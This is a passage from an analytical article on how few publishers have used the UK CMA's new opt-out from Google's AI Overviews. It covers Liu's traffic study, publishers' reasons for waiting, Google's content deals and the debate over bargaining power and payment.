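Such a rise is plausible, because some people who would have clicked the site's link in the AI Overview may scroll down and click the ordinary one. The ten-publisher example leaves this out, so it may exaggerate what a publisher would lose by opting out. But a site that gets 210 of its 1,000 clicks from AI features would need its other 790 to rise by 27% to make up the loss. One month of data from a site about search marketing can't show what would happen to a newspaper, whose traffic also changes with the news.

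### How few sites have left

Liu, of Washington University in St. Louis, looked for signs that other sites had opted out in the first eleven weeks after Google opened the control to everyone. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu searched for sites that still ranked in the ordinary results but Google had stopped citing in AI Overviews.

The study focuses on about 22,000 sites that had already blocked at least one AI crawler or set Google-Extended, since their publishers seem most likely to want to opt out. It compares them with about 180,000 sites that had blocked none, using archived US results pages for 129,000 search terms. Each term has three pages, two from before 31 August and one from after.

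Almost none of the sites that block AI crawlers opted out in the first week. Liu had records of the 50 most recent AI Overview citations for each of 14,871 such sites. A site that opted out would have stopped gaining citations that day, but more than 99.5% were still gaining them about a week after the control opened.

Liu looked for smaller changes up to mid-November using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. On the same search terms, the share of AI Overviews that cited sites blocking Google-Extended fell from 45.0% to 44.4%, a drop of 0.6 percentage points. For sites that blocked nothing, it fell from 50.3% to 48.1%, a drop of 2.2 points. The share for blocking sites therefore fell by 1.6 points less, whereas it would have fallen by more if those sites had been leaving AI Overviews.

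These figures limit the influence of very large sites. After Liu also adjusted for each site's rank and for differences between results pages, the gap was 1.1 points. Part of that gap probably reflects a trend that began before August. Assuming the trend continued, the remaining gap would be only 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to 1.46. Google had cited the blocking sites about 43% of the time, so even at the bottom of that range, the share of blocking sites that had left would be only about 2 percentage points higher than the share of other sites.

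Without the limit on large sites, the blocking sites did 2.6 points worse. Amazon, Reddit and the medical archive PubMed Central account for this, and none of them left entirely. Google's citations of Amazon fell from 60% to 25% in early September, but its citations of eBay, which doesn't block Google-Extended, fell by about as much, so Google had probably changed how it chose sources.

Liu also followed 423 of the larger blocking sites and found only one that may have opted out, Reuters. In September, Google cited Reuters on half of the pages where it ranked, but in November it cited Reuters on none of 108, while Reuters' ordinary listings kept their snippets. An opt-out would produce this pattern, but Reuters hasn't said whether it used the control. The general manager of Reuters Digital said in June that the company would evaluate the control, "probably testing as well". Google cited the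 sites of Penske Media and Chegg, an education company, as often as before, although both had sued Google over AI Overviews. A US court dismissed their cases in 2026, and both have appealed.

The study could easily miss a site that excluded only one folder, or one that left for a week between two captures. Nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended do so through a one-click Cloudflare setting, so they may not have strong views about AI Overviews. Liu found no departures among 54 UK sites during the summer test, but he used US results pages. Google hasn't said whether exclusions made during the test applied abroad.

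Even so, the main finding is convincing, because Liu reached it with two sets of data and several methods. Publishers had rarely used the older way of opting out either. Only 0.2% of listings in the data had no snippet, which indicates a nosnippet tag or a blocked page.

Liu concludes that fear of losing search traffic was not the reason these sites had stayed in AI Overviews. That seems right for a site deciding alone. But publishers can stay in AI Overviews without being content with them. In the ten-publisher example, nobody opts out, although all ten would prefer that the AI Overview didn't exist. Liu acknowledges this, and adds that publishers might also be waiting for evidence or for somebody else to go first.

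### What publishers are waiting for

Publishers' own explanations fit several of these reasons. In June, Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* called the opt-out a theoretical right. The same week, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google had offered sites the choice without giving them the click data they needed to make it.

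By the autumn little had changed. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the review site Trusted Reviews. He expected the click data to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when publishers that earn commission on sales would least want to experiment, but it arrived four days after Black Friday. Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce at the *Daily Mail*, said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". The *Economist* hadn't tested the control either, though Josh Muncke, who leads its work on generative AI, wanted to base more decisions on data.

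Publishers now have some of that data, but not enough to tell whether opting out would help them. Wilson-Beales found that AI impressions in Search had risen on every site he checked, while click-through rates had fallen on most. The gap between impressions and clicks was especially wide in Discover. A publisher can use the new reports to estimate the clicks it would lose by opting out, but not how many people would click its ordinary link instead. It can learn that only by opting out.

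Google has also begun to tag links from AI Overviews and AI Mode for UK users, as the CMA wanted. Southern (2026), in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, found that the tag stays in the link when a reader shares it. If a reader clicks through to the hosepipe article and sends its address to 30 neighbours, the newspaper could count up to 31 visits from AI answers when there was only one, unless it also checked which site each visitor came from.

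Some people in the industry think publishers should stop waiting. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported that publishers at a Press Gazette conference on 30 June heard it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out. Eugene Huang, a panellist, called the CMA's decision "pretty historic". He co-founded Prorata, an AI company that shares revenue with publishers and sponsored the panel, so he has a commercial interest in publishers having alternatives to Google. But there is a good case for experimenting. A publisher with many sites could exclude one for a month and compare it with the others, which would give the whole industry better evidence than it has now.

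### Deals that discourage leaving

Google's payments give some publishers another reason to stay in AI Overviews. Tobitt cited a *New York Post* report from June that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. She also reported that publishers could not opt out under the new deals. If both reports are accurate, a publisher cannot take Google's money and also use the opt-out right the CMA has just given it.

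Paying publishers to stay probably doesn't break the CMA's rule, which lets Google negotiate over how publishers use the controls. But the deals may weaken the rule in practice, because each large publisher that signs one is a source Google can rely on if others leave. In the ten-publisher example, if Google pays two publishers to stay, the other eight can no longer make the AI Overview disappear, even if they all opt out together.

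However, the deals don't explain most of the low take-up. Liu cites trade press reports from September that Google pays about a hundred publishers for contributing to AI answers, but thousands of smaller sites that block AI crawlers have stayed too. Buttle thinks Google's wider aim is to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay voluntarily and don't demand another form of payment. Google has recently made links in its AI answers more prominent and added carousels of timely articles, which is consistent with Buttle's view but also with simply trying to make a better product.

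### Bargaining power and payment

The CMA said in June that its rule would help correct the imbalance of bargaining power between Google and publishers. A publisher can now threaten to withhold its articles without risking its own search traffic.

For most publishers, though, the threat to leave is still weak. A publisher in the ten-publisher example loses a click by leaving, while Google loses almost nothing and so has no reason to pay it to stay. The ten together could ask for much more, because each would gain 6 clicks per 1,000 searches if the AI Overview disappeared. If a visit is worth 2p, they should refuse any offer below 12p each, or £1.20 in total, per 1,000 searches. Liu similarly expects the opt-out to be worth most to publishers that are hard to replace or that act together, and notes that they might win payment without leaving. However, an agreement among competitors to withhold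 their content could raise problems under competition law.

A newspaper that opts out of AI Overviews can lose readers to rivals that choose to stay in. Foreign rivals have the same right to opt out, because the CMA's rule covers publishers in every country.

In April, Cohen and Davies (2026) predicted in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* that publishers would gain little from opting out. Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022. Cohen and Davies distinguish Google's power over publishers as suppliers of content from its power over where readers go. An opt-out addresses only the supply of content, but they think the main harm is that Google keeps readers on its own pages. Liu's results support their prediction that few publishers would leave, but don't establish which harm is greater.

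In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help*, Davies lists several ways an opt-out could make things worse. One is that AI answers could become politically biased if publishers on one side left more often than those on the other. Liu cites evidence that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. If those reputable sites also left AI Overviews, the answers could become less reliable. Too few have left so far for this to matter.

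Cohen and Davies suggest two alternatives. Google could pay a licence fee for the content in its AI Overviews, although Davies concedes that this might make publishers dependent on Google and that earlier attempts to impose such fees have failed. Regulators could instead temporarily restrict AI Overviews. This would give readers a results page without an AI answer, which no single publisher can do. It would also remove a feature that many people may find useful, though the experiment in which satisfaction didn't change suggests that they might not miss it much. The Decoder wants either a legal duty to pay or a court order separating AI answers from ordinary search.

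The CMA has not ruled out going further. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had asked it to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. In January, the CMA planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act. In June, after Google announced more AI features for Search, it wrote that it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. It gave no date or criteria for doing so.

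To judge whether the rule is working, the CMA will look at how many publishers use the controls, how much traffic they keep and what deals they sign with Google. It regards new deals as a possible sign that Google has more reason to pay, but if the deals also stop publishers from opting out, they could equally mean that the opt-out is becoming less effective. Low take-up could mean either that publishers value their links in AI answers or that each would lose too much by opting out before the others, so the CMA will also need to ask publishers why they stayed.
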